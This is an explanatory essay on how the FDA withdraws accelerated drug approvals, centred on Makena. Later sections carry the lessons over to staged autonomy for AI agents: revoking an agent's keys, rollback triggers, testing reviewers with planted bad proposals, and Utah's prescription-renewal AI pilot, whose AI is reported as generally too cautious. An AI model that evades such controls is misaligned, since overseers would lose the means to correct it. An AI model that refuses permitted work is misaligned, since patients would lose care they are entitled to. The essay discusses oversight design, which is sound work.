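The last row uses the drug centre's count for PROLONG. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* gives 5.6 and 5.0 per cent. In both counts, the babies in the drug group did slightly worse.

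### Whether PROLONG tested the wrong women

Covis accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit but argued that the trial had enrolled women whose risk of premature birth was too low. In the Meis trial 59 per cent of participants were Black, compared with 7 per cent in PROLONG, and Black women in the United States have a higher rate of premature birth. PROLONG's participants were also more likely to have a partner, had more education, and were less likely to use tobacco, alcohol or drugs. Only about 2 per cent had a short cervix, another risk factor. Covis also doubted whether doctors in Russia and Ukraine had dated the women's earlier births correctly. The company said the trial was too small to detect a difference because there were so few premature births in either group.

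The two groups of women differed, but a factor that raises a woman's risk does not necessarily change how well a drug works for her. Suppose a drug prevents a third of premature births in everyone who takes it. It would cut the rate from 54 to 36 per cent in the higher-risk group and from 21 to 14 per cent in the lower-risk group. The lower-risk group would see a smaller absolute reduction, but the drug would be just as effective proportionally. In PROLONG, the rate of birth before 37 weeks was 22 per cent on placebo and 23 per cent on the drug.

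Covis's explanation therefore works only if Makena helps high-risk women and does nothing for others. The drug centre looked for this pattern in both trials. In the Meis trial, the drug appeared to work about equally well in Black women and other women, and in women with one earlier premature birth and those with several. In PROLONG, it did not appear to work in any of these groups. The centre also analysed the PROLONG participants who had at least two of five risk factors that the sponsor had named. Among these higher-risk women, 23.6 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 21.8 per cent of those on placebo.

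These comparisons are limited because only 114 Black women took part in PROLONG, and a trial needs far more people to show that a drug works differently in two groups than to show that it works at all. The drug centre found no sign of a difference, but it could not rule one out.

Covis was partly right about the size of the trial. The sponsor had expected about 17 per cent of newborns in the placebo group to come to harm, but only about 5 per cent did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the 35 per cent reduction in harm that the sponsor hoped for. Its chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction in births before 35 weeks was about 64 per cent, compared with the 98 per cent the sponsor had planned for.

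PROLONG was large enough to test the drug's effect on births before 37 weeks, the outcome on which the FDA had approved it. The drug centre calculated that the trial had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction. The results were compatible with anything from 12 per cent fewer such births to 28 per cent more. The Meis results had suggested 19 to 46 per cent fewer, a range that does not overlap with PROLONG's. Small numbers can make a promising result fall short of statistical significance, but Dr Ellenberg of the FDA's advisory committee observed that PROLONG's results showed no trend in the drug's favour.

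The trial's staff had checked the gestational age of earlier births against birth weight and excluded women whose earlier baby was too heavy to have been premature. Any remaining errors should have affected the drug and placebo groups about equally, because the women were randomly assigned.

The sponsor, AMAG, found groups in which Makena seemed to work, but only after it had seen the results. In 2020 it selected the American sites that had enrolled at least ten women and where at least 20 per cent of the placebo group had delivered early. At these sites, the drug appeared to cut births before 35 weeks by 48 per cent.

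Choosing sites this way would make even a useless drug look effective. Suppose every hospital has five women on placebo, and a fifth of all women deliver early whether they take the drug or the placebo. By chance, about a third of the hospitals will have no early births in their placebo group, and the rule excludes them. In the remaining hospitals, the average rate of early birth rises to about 30 per cent in the placebo group but stays at 20 per cent in the drug group, so the drug seems to prevent a third of early births.

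By 2022 Covis had switched to a different group, 87 of the 1,708 women. It also used a new outcome, the time from joining the trial to delivery, counted only up to week 35. This measure counts a stillbirth the same as a live birth on the same day. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating", meaning it could suggest a new trial but not replace one.

Evidence from outside these two trials does little to support Covis's case. The drug centre reviewed placebo-controlled trials in women pregnant with twins or triplets and in women with HIV, as well as five observational studies of women like those in the Meis trial. None found that the drug prevented premature births. *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, which pools placebo-controlled trials, also reports no significant effect. The most favourable estimate, from an international analysis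 of individual patients' data, was a 17 per cent reduction in the rate of birth before 34 weeks, with a plausible range from a 32 per cent reduction to a 1 per cent increase.

A small benefit therefore remains possible, but the drug centre has the better argument. Covis had to assume that the drug works differently in high-risk and low-risk women, which the Meis trial, its best evidence, did not show. A simpler explanation is that the Meis trial greatly overstated the drug's effect because it was fairly small, stopped early, and by chance had an unusually high rate of preterm birth in its placebo group.

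### The hearing

Covis and the drug centre presented their cases at a public hearing from 17 to 19 October 2022. It was only the second of its kind, according to Citeline's *Makena Follows Avastin’s Path With US FDA Hearing On Accelerated Approval Withdrawal*. Celia Witten, deputy director of the FDA's separate centre for biological products, presided. An advisory committee with 15 voting members, most of them obstetricians, listened and then voted on three questions, as described by Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*:

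| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did PROLONG confirm that Makena benefits newborns? | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Does the evidence show that Makena reduces repeat premature births? | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Should Makena stay on the market during a new trial? | 1 | 14 | 0 |

Even members who voted against the drug did not say that PROLONG had proved it ineffective. Ellenberg thought they knew no more about whether it worked than they had before anyone studied it. The member who abstained did so because nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective either. But American drug law requires the sponsor to show that a drug works, so uncertainty about whether it works counts against the drug.

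Twenty members of the public also spoke. Several patients credited Makena with a healthy pregnancy. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results in American women of colour should count for more than results in white European women. Elise Erickson, a nurse-midwife and researcher, answered that race is a social category and a poor guide to how a hormone acts. She said that women traumatised by one premature birth may do anything to avoid another, which makes them a vulnerable group that everyone has a duty to protect. Some speakers accused others of hiding financial ties to the company.

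People disagreed about whether Makena was safe. The label warned of blood clots, allergic reactions and depression, and one study had linked the drug to cancer in the children of women who took it, although the FDA considered that evidence inconclusive. Adam Urato, a doctor, cited DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women for over 30 years before its harms became clear. Sally Greenberg of the National Consumers League saw no safety problem in the trials or in later monitoring. In PROLONG, 57.3 per cent of women on the drug and 57.8 per cent on placebo reported some adverse event, according to Sibai and colleagues, one of whom worked for AMAG. But the placebo was also a weekly injection, so the comparison does not measure the pain and infections that injections cause.

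Doctors' organisations had been slow to withdraw their support for the drug. On 25 October 2019, the day PROLONG appeared online, the two main American societies of obstetricians said they still supported its use if doctor and patient decided on it together. Covis told the hearing that use had fallen by 45 per cent since then, so more than half had continued.

Much of the argument was about whether a new trial would be easier with Makena on the market or off it. Covis cited a survey in which 78 per cent of healthcare providers said they would probably recommend a placebo-controlled trial of an approved product, but the question omitted that the FDA had approved the product for the condition under study. The committee's patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than risk a placebo. One doctor on the committee feared instead that women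 would refuse a drug the FDA had just removed. PROLONG's recruitment supports the patient representative's view. The drug centre expected another trial to take about ten years, so Makena could have been on sale for two decades without confirmation of its benefit.

Covis also warned that withdrawal would leave Black women without any approved treatment and push patients towards compounded versions made under looser rules. On the lack of alternatives, Ellenberg told the committee, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The one member who voted to keep Makena shared the worry about compounding. Witten, who recommended withdrawal, replied that compounding was hard to predict and that keeping an unproven drug approved was the wrong way to deal with it.

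### Where four years went

AMAG announced on 8 March 2019 that the PROLONG trial had missed both its main outcomes. The FDA withdrew the drug 49 months later. The dates below come from Witten, the drug centre's briefing and the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March to 29 October 2019 | 8 | AMAG proposes a new label, and an advisory committee meets |
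| To 5 October 2020 | 11 | The drug centre weighs the committee's advice, then proposes withdrawal |
| To 4 December 2020 | 2 | AMAG asks for a hearing and submits its evidence |
| To 18 August 2021 | 8 | The agency considers the request and grants it |
| To 17 October 2022 | 14 | Both sides prepare for the hearing |
| To 19 January 2023 | 3 | The hearing takes place, and Witten writes her report |
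| To 6 April 2023 | 3 | Both sides reply, and the agency decides |

The 2019 committee agreed unanimously that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, and voted 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not show that Makena worked. It was more divided on what to do, voting 9 to 7 for withdrawing the drug rather than keeping it on sale during a new trial. Over the following months AMAG twice proposed to study patients' records and outcomes without random assignment. The drug centre declined to meet the company about either proposal, the second time on the grounds that such studies could not outweigh a negative randomised trial.

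After the centre proposed withdrawal, the sponsor, AMAG, had 15 days to request a hearing and a further 30 to send its evidence. It requested the hearing in nine days and got an extra month for the evidence. The rules set no deadline for the agency's reply, which took more than eight months. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, recused herself because she had been involved in the case at the drug centre, and passed her role to the chief scientist, Denise Hinton. Hinton announced the recusal in the same letter that granted the hearing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay the recusal caused.

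Preparing for the three-day hearing took 14 months, longer than any other stage. Witten had to settle disputes over which documents the two sides could demand, agree on the form of their written arguments and draft the questions for the committee. To assemble the committee, she asked both sides what expertise it needed and invited professional societies to nominate people. Nine of its 16 members, including one without a vote, were temporary appointments. Some of this care was necessary because one part of the FDA was accusing a company before another part of the FDA, and Covis had reason to want a presiding officer and committee from outside the drug centre.

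In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. That would have let a woman who had just started the injections finish the course. The drug centre told Pink Sheet, in *Makena*, that it preferred a formal order, which would remove the generic versions at the same time. Commissioner Robert Califf and the new chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, issued the order on 6 April, with immediate effect for Makena and eight generics. They refused the request for more time, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*.

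By March 2019, the evidence had failed to confirm that Makena had a benefit, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years. The law allowed the FDA to withdraw the drug on that ground alone, and the sponsor never disputed that a benefit had not been confirmed. No new trial of Makena began while the agency deliberated. Those four years were therefore spent removing the drug rather than waiting for evidence, a distinction that is hard to make when a confirmatory trial is late.

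## Why approvals are slow to withdraw

Makena's makers fought withdrawal harder than most companies do. By April 2026, sponsors had appealed only three FDA proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The three proposals concerned Makena, Avastin for breast cancer, and Pepaxto for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Far more often, the FDA asks the company to give up the approval and the company agrees. The agency withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, most of them this way.

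### How approvals end

Sponsors can use the same legal route to withdraw a drug for different reasons. FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* (2026) lists the liver drug Ocaliva and the cancer drug Tazverik under the same rule for voluntary requests. Ocaliva's maker requested withdrawal because the FDA asked it to, although it disagreed with the agency about the drug, while Tazverik's maker acted on a warning sign in its own trial.

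Ipsen withdrew its cancer drug Tazverik because of harm to patients. The FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval in January 2020 for a rare soft-tissue cancer and in June 2020 for follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system (Oncology Nursing News, 2026). In a later trial that added Tazverik to two other lymphoma drugs, some patients developed new blood cancers. The trial's independent monitoring committee advised that the risks might outweigh the benefits. On 9 March 2026, Ipsen announced that it was withdrawing Tazverik for every use in all its markets (Ipsen, 2026).

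The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumours. It then failed its confirmatory trial, which enrolled 724 patients. Those on Zepzelca alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy drugs. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result on 12 June 2026, and the approval for this use ended on 30 September, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026).

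Aduhelm's confirmatory trial never finished, so nobody will learn from it whether the drug helped patients. On 31 January 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug, and spend much of the money on its other Alzheimer's drugs. The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy. Patients with a prescription could continue taking Aduhelm until 1 November, according to BrightFocus' *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued*.

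| Drug and use | Approved | Negative evidence | Exit | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylotarg, leukaemia | 2000 | By 2010 | 2010 | Sponsor's request |
| Avastin, breast cancer | 22 February 2008 | By late 2010 | 18 November 2011 | FDA order after a hearing |
| Makena, premature birth | 3 February 2011 | 8 March 2019 | 6 April 2023 | FDA order after a hearing |
| Ocaliva, liver disease (US) | 2016 | By 2024 | Announced 11 September 2025 | Sponsor, at the FDA's request |
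| Ocaliva, liver disease (EU) | December 2016 | By 2024 | August 2024 | European Commission decision |
| Tazverik, two cancers | January and June 2020 | March 2026 | Announced 9 March 2026 | Sponsor's decision |
| Zepzelca, lung cancer | June 2020 | 12 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Sponsor's request |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | 26 February 2021 | 7 May 2021 | 23 February 2024 | FDA order, new procedure |
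| Aduhelm, Alzheimer's disease | 7 June 2021 | None, trial abandoned | Announced 31 January 2024 | Sponsor's decision |

How quickly an approval is withdrawn depends largely on whether the sponsor contests it. Jazz gave up one use of Zepzelca in less than four months, but it could keep selling the drug for another use, as maintenance treatment alongside a second drug. Makena had only one approved use, so withdrawal would take it off the market.

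US and European regulators responded differently to the same failed trial of Ocaliva, a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, which slowly destroys the bile ducts. In 2021 the FDA restricted the drug's use after finding 25 cases of serious liver injury, according to epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025). The confirmatory trial then failed to show that patients on the drug had fewer deaths or liver transplants. The European Medicines Agency recommended revoking the authorisation in June 2024, and the European Commission did so in August, although a court temporarily suspended the decision.

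The FDA also refused Ocaliva full approval in 2024, but the accelerated approval remained in place, so the drug stayed on sale in the United States while the agency considered more data. These included a comparison with the records of untreated patients, and that comparison favoured the drug. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, halted the American trials and asked the maker, Intercept, to withdraw the drug. Intercept complied about a year after the Commission's decision.

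### What holds a withdrawal up

Like a late confirmatory trial, an appeal makes the company money because the drug stays on sale in the meantime. A drug earning $10 million a month would bring in $300 million over the 30 months between the FDA's proposal to withdraw Makena and its final order, far more than the legal fees. For drugs with ordinary approval, the wait for a hearing can be even longer. According to RAPS (2026), the FDA granted a hearing in August 2026 on a generic version of the attention-deficit drug methylphenidate, whose approval it had first proposed to withdraw in October 2016.

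Even a forced withdrawal may change little if doctors keep prescribing the drug and insurers keep paying for it. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. By late 2010 four more trials had failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival gain to deaths caused by the treatment. The maker, Genentech, appealed, and the FDA held a two-day hearing in June 2011. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval for breast cancer that November.

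Avastin remained on sale for colon, lung and other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, at about $88,000 a year, according to California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*. Medicare had already said it would pay for the drug regardless of the FDA's decision. It has to cover unapproved uses of cancer drugs if they are listed in certain reference works, one of which is published by a network of major cancer hospitals. The network's breast cancer specialists reaffirmed Avastin's listing in July 2011, shortly after the FDA's advisers had voted to revoke the approval, according to The New York Times' *F.D.A. Revokes Approval of Avastin as Breast Cancer Drug*.

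Medicare, by contrast, covered Aduhelm, which initially cost $56,000 a year, only on the condition that more clinical evidence be collected. Biogen later looked for partners or outside funding to continue developing the drug and found none. The company did not blame Medicare, but a drugmaker has little reason to finish an expensive trial of a drug that few insurers will pay for. An insurer can therefore help end sales of a drug that is still approved, or help a use continue after its approval has been withdrawn.

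Patients often resist withdrawing a drug's approval because they believe the drug is helping them. A woman who is alive two years after starting Avastin can't know how long she would have lived without it, and neither can her doctor. Comparing many patients shows only the drug's average effect, so she may still be one of the few who did well because of it.

Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy helped restore access to Elevidys, a gene therapy that costs $3.2 million per patient. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave it full approval for patients who could walk, because families considered it meaningful that boys improved on other measures, such as the time they take to stand up. After several patients died of liver failure,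 the agency bypassed its usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that the maker, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug. Parents campaigned against the decision, and the agency eventually allowed treatment again for patients who can walk.

A drug is harder to remove from the market when patients have no alternative. According to pharmaphorum's *Intercept pulls Ocaliva off the market in the US*, Ocaliva was the only option for patients whose standard treatment had failed for most of its time on the market. By the time it was withdrawn, they had two others. The new drugs made Ocaliva much easier to remove, even though they didn't change the evidence about it.

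The FDA may also be reluctant to reverse itself. The centre that approved a drug is normally the one that proposes its withdrawal, so officials have to reverse their own colleagues' decision. They rarely give this as a reason for waiting, so its effect is hard to measure. The surge in cancer withdrawals since 2021 suggests that the reluctance can fade once withdrawals become routine. Accelerated approvals rest on incomplete evidence, so an agency that grants many of them should expect some of the drugs to prove ineffective.

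### The case for going slowly

A drug that works can still fail its confirmatory trial. Suppose half of all conditionally approved drugs work, and each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't exist. Of 200 drugs, about 20 of the 100 that work would fail, along with about 98 of the 100 that don't. About 17 per cent of the drugs that fail would therefore be ones that work, and a regulator who withdrew every drug on the day its trial failed would lose them.

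A drug may also have advantages that the main result leaves out. In the Zepzelca trial, 35 per cent of patients on the drug alone had severe side effects, compared with 64 per cent of those on older chemotherapy. Some patients might reasonably accept a risk of dying sooner in exchange for an easier treatment.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and experts, who accepted that a drug may sometimes stay on the market after an ambiguous trial result. A slower process also gives patients time to comment and to prepare for a change of treatment. The Elevidys shipping halt didn't give patients that time, and the agency had to back down.

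But delaying a withdrawal corrects a mistaken trial only if somebody uses the time to gather better evidence. If 17 per cent of failed drugs work, then during the delay patients also keep taking the 83 per cent that don't. Genentech argued that some women benefited from Avastin, but Hamburg found that the company had not identified a group in whom the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. She therefore withdrew the breast cancer approval entirely instead of narrowing it, and Genentech said it would run a new study.

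Regulators can also reapprove a withdrawn drug. Mylotarg, an antibody that carries a poison into leukaemia cells, won accelerated approval in 2000. A confirmatory trial found no benefit and significantly more deaths from the treatment's side effects, and Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010. The FDA approved it again on 1 September 2017 (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Approves Pfizer’s Mylotarg 7 Years After it was Pulled*). The new approval was for a lower dose, a different schedule and a different group of patients.

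The version of Mylotarg that Pfizer withdrew from the American market was killing patients, and keeping it on sale would have exposed them to the wrong dose for longer. Supporters of slow withdrawal could still point out that the drug was then off the market for seven years. The possibility of re-approval makes a quick withdrawal less risky, provided that someone is still willing to pay for research on a drug that no longer has sales.

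### The faster procedure of 2022

Before December 2022 the law on accelerated approval said little about how to withdraw one, beyond offering the sponsor an informal hearing. FDORA, the law that also strengthened the rules on confirmatory trials, replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance published that December, sets out the steps:

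1. The centre that approved the drug discusses the problem with the sponsor and normally consults an advisory committee.
2. If it still wants to withdraw the drug, it sends the sponsor a written proposal with its reasons.
3. The sponsor generally has 30 days to appeal in writing, and the public has 30 days to comment.
4. The sponsor may also ask to meet the commissioner or a deputy who took no part in the proposal.
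5. The commissioner or deputy decides, and the agency publishes a response to the public comments.

Some details seem designed to prevent another Makena. The sponsor can't demand a second advisory committee if one has already considered the case. It should generally rely on evidence it showed that committee, and the official who hears the appeal may disregard a new analysis unless the sponsor had a good reason for holding it back. If a legal ground for withdrawal exists, the agency generally intends to withdraw the drug "in the absence of unusual circumstances". A sponsor that misses its deadline may lose the right to appeal.

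The FDA has used the procedure against an unwilling sponsor once, for Pepaxto. It had approved the drug based on 97 patients in a trial without a control group. Ten weeks later, it received the first results of the confirmatory trial, in which 495 patients took either Pepaxto or an older drug, pomalidomide, each with a steroid. Pepaxto did not delay the growth of the cancer, and median survival was about five months shorter among patients who took it. The estimated risk of death was 10 per cent higher, with a plausible range from 15 per cent lower to 44 per cent higher, so the harm was uncertain.

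Contrary to the plan it had agreed with the FDA, the drug's maker, Oncopeptides, then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group whose cancer had not been confirmed as growing. After this change, Pepaxto appeared to delay growth by a median of 1.9 months, though patients who took it still died sooner. In October 2021, six days before an advisory committee was due to discuss the drug, Oncopeptides asked the FDA to withdraw the drug's approval, and the agency cancelled the meeting. The company took back its request in January 2022, according to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024). The committee met that September and voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

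The FDA proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023 and completed it 231 days later, on 23 February 2024. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) compares this with 11 months for Avastin and 30 months for Makena. According to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*, Peter Marks, the official who decided the appeal, attributed the speed to the clear steps and the absence of a hearing. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, was less impressed because the withdrawal had taken more than 60 meetings.

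The new procedure sped up only the last part of the process. The FDA had the negative results for 26 months before it proposed withdrawal, including almost ten months after the committee's vote. Once the procedure began, the sponsor filed its appeal in 28 days and met Marks on day 87. The decision took the remaining 144 days. The law sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The procedure may matter more as a threat, because a company that expects to lose within eight months has less to gain from an appeal than one that expects to hold out for 30 months. But withdrawals of cancer drug approvals were already rising before Congress passed the law, so the threat can't explain the whole increase. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024).

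### Taking autonomy back from an AI agent

The FDA removed breast cancer from Avastin's label, but doctors could still prescribe the drug for it. Withdrawing an AI agent's permissions is easier to enforce. If a provider runs the model on its own computers, it can cut off one customer's agent, or every customer's, within minutes. A customer can also stop its own agent by cancelling the passwords and keys the agent uses to access the customer's systems.

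This changes if the developer has made the model's weights public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run a copy. A company that runs a copy can still cancel its own agent's keys, but neither the developer nor a regulator can switch off copies on other people's machines. A regulator can only forbid certain uses and look for people who break the rule. Caution has to come before the weights are public, because no one can recall them afterwards.

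Even when a company can cut an agent's autonomy in minutes, it may not want to. The agent saves wages every month it keeps working, much as a drug keeps earning money while its maker appeals a withdrawal. Managers who praised the agent may not want to admit a mistake, and staff may like it because it has spared them from getting up at night. If the company has dismissed its engineers, it has no one else to do the work, like a patient with no other treatment.

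Under its conditional licence, the invented company's server agent handles 1,200 incidents a month. The other 300 take two hours each, which occupies four engineers working 150 hours a month. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to check each repair the agent proposes. If the agent needs approval before every change, the checks take 400 hours a month, or almost three more engineers. If the company switches the agent off, the engineers' work grows by 2,400 hours a month, which requires 16 more people.

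The company can probably find three engineers in an emergency but not 16. It should therefore plan to move the agent back to an earlier stage, which it can staff, and reserve a complete shutdown for the rare case when even the agent's proposals are dangerous.

A company can keep its staff and still be unable to manage without the agent. Engineers who only approve the agent's repairs may forget how to make their own, and new engineers may never learn. Such a loss of skill is harder to measure than a loss of staff. The agent may also have changed the systems so much that nobody else understands them.

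### The server agent's withdrawal rule

The conditional licence gave the agent a larger share of the incidents but no new kinds of action. Moving its permissions back one stage therefore returns it to stage two, where it may make only changes that staff can undo. The licence now applies the stopping rule to everyday work as well as the trial stages, and it specifies how far each trigger sends the agent back.

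| Trigger | What happens at once |
|---|---|
| A progress report is more than a week late | Back to stage two |
| Two lesser failures of the same kind within a month | Back to stage two |
| One serious failure | Back to stage one, where the agent asks before every change |

The company's software applies the rule by cancelling the agent's keys, so no manager has to decide during an outage. Any engineer can also apply it by hand, since software may not detect that data has gone missing.

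The rule will sometimes send a good agent back to stage one. Suppose the agent causes one serious failure per 10,000 incidents and handles 14,400 incidents a year. It has about a 76 per cent chance of returning to stage one at least once in the year. If a review then takes five days, the engineers spend about 67 hours checking repairs that were probably fine. Suppose instead that a faulty update has raised the failure rate to one in 100. Leaving the agent's repairs unchecked for the same five days would lead to about two more serious failures, and most companies would rather spend the 67 hours.

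The outside review comes after the cut in permissions and must finish within five days. The agent's team must show either that the agent did not cause the failure or that they have found and fixed the fault. If the reviewer clears the agent, it gets its permissions back at once. Otherwise, it stays at the lower stage and must earn each higher stage again with a new run of clean results.

The server agent's team can appeal for as long as it likes, because the agent stays at the lower stage in the meantime. Delay therefore works against the team, which has to produce the evidence. Makena's sponsor also had to show that its drug worked, but it could keep selling the drug throughout the dispute.

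Suddenly withdrawing an agent's access can cause damage. If the agent loses access while moving a database, the records may be split between the old and new locations. The licence should list the tasks that are dangerous to interrupt and name an engineer to finish or reverse each one. Covis asked for time to wind down Makena so that women could complete their injections, which was a fair request for a drug with no clear sign of harm. The same request would have been unreasonable for Tazverik, where harm was the concern. Likewise, the agent should not finish a task that is causing the failure.

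The comparison incidents keep the engineers in practice at making repairs, but not at checking the agent's repairs. Every three months, the company should return the agent to stage one for a day, without warning, and plant a few bad proposals. If the engineers fall behind or approve the bad proposals, the company should give the agent fewer incidents until they can cope.

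## AI systems already authorised in stages

In January 2026 an AI system began handling prescription renewals in Utah under rules that closely resemble phased drug trials. At first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, doctors check the AI's decisions only after it has acted, and eventually they check only a sample. The Utah pilots are thus a working example of staged autonomy in one narrow field.

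Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for one company at a time. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the waiver. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

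The AI therefore operates under the state's promise not to enforce certain rules while the company keeps to its agreement. The state can withdraw that promise at any time, for any reason. This differs from a drug's approval, which the FDA cannot withdraw at will. The agency needed four years to remove Makena.

### 250 patients and 192 drugs

Doctronic, which offers medical advice from a chatbot and video visits with doctors, was the first company to get an agreement for prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

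The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it must pass the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

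The agreement's original list of 192 drugs left out controlled substances but included blood thinners and flecainide, one of the two heart rhythm drugs that investigators stopped giving patients in 1989 because too many were dying. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some people but have to watch for heart disease that would make it dangerous. The state later removed flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

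In the original plan, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

By the rule of three, if an AI handles 250 cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,250 such cases, the limit falls to about 0.24 per cent. An AI that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases still has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 250 without one. If it then handled 2,000 renewals a month, it would make about 20 serious errors each month.

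The bound also treats all renewals alike. The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug, and a few common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs would probably account for most of the patients, so the AI could have left the first phase without handling a blood thinner.

The state has since changed this rule. Each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has moved on. That is a large improvement, although a clean record on one heart drug is still weak evidence about another.

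### Head counts and results

In the first phase, Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often the reviewing doctor agrees with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. A case count determines when officials look at the results, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. Taken literally, the plan moves the AI to the next phase once the 250th patient is done.

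The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the AI must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, and that the state's AI policy office must approve the move. But officials can decide what is good enough after they have seen the results. A drug trial's sponsor has to name the main outcome and the statistical test beforehand, because people tend to judge results they hoped for generously.

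The measures used in the first two phases don't show whether patients stay well. The third phase adds customer satisfaction and speed, but clinical outcomes are left to an annual review. Agreement with a doctor is therefore a surrogate endpoint, and a questionable one. Doctronic notes in its own proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. Perfect agreement might only mean that the AI was as hasty as the doctors, and an AI would score lower for catching a problem that a doctor had missed.

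The reviewing doctor sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, so the two judgements aren't independent. A better test would have some doctors decide the same cases without seeing the recommendation, and would include a few cases where the right answer is to refuse.

Before the pilot, Doctronic offered evidence from a different task. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81 per cent of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. A patient with a sore throat and a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years need different things from a doctor, so the study was roughly equivalent to animal data in drug development, which gives a reason to start testing under supervision.

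### The first results

After about three months, the state reported that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic had rated each disagreement between its AI and the doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but officials judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

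In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget, and the doctors agreed with most of its recommendations. According to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, and the system is generally too cautious.

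The rate at which doctors agree with each other is a sensible benchmark for an AI, since it cannot agree with two doctors who disagree. But an average rate doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. If the AI and the doctors differ on 5 per cent of prescription renewals, all of those could be about whether to wait for a blood test, or a few could involve dangerous drug combinations.

The AI's record also looks better because it hands over more than a quarter of its cases, presumably the harder ones, and doctors judge its recommendations only on the rest. This is a fair test as long as the AI keeps handing over the same kinds of case. If Doctronic later adjusts the system to hand over only 10 per cent, which would save money, the earlier results will not cover the extra cases it keeps.

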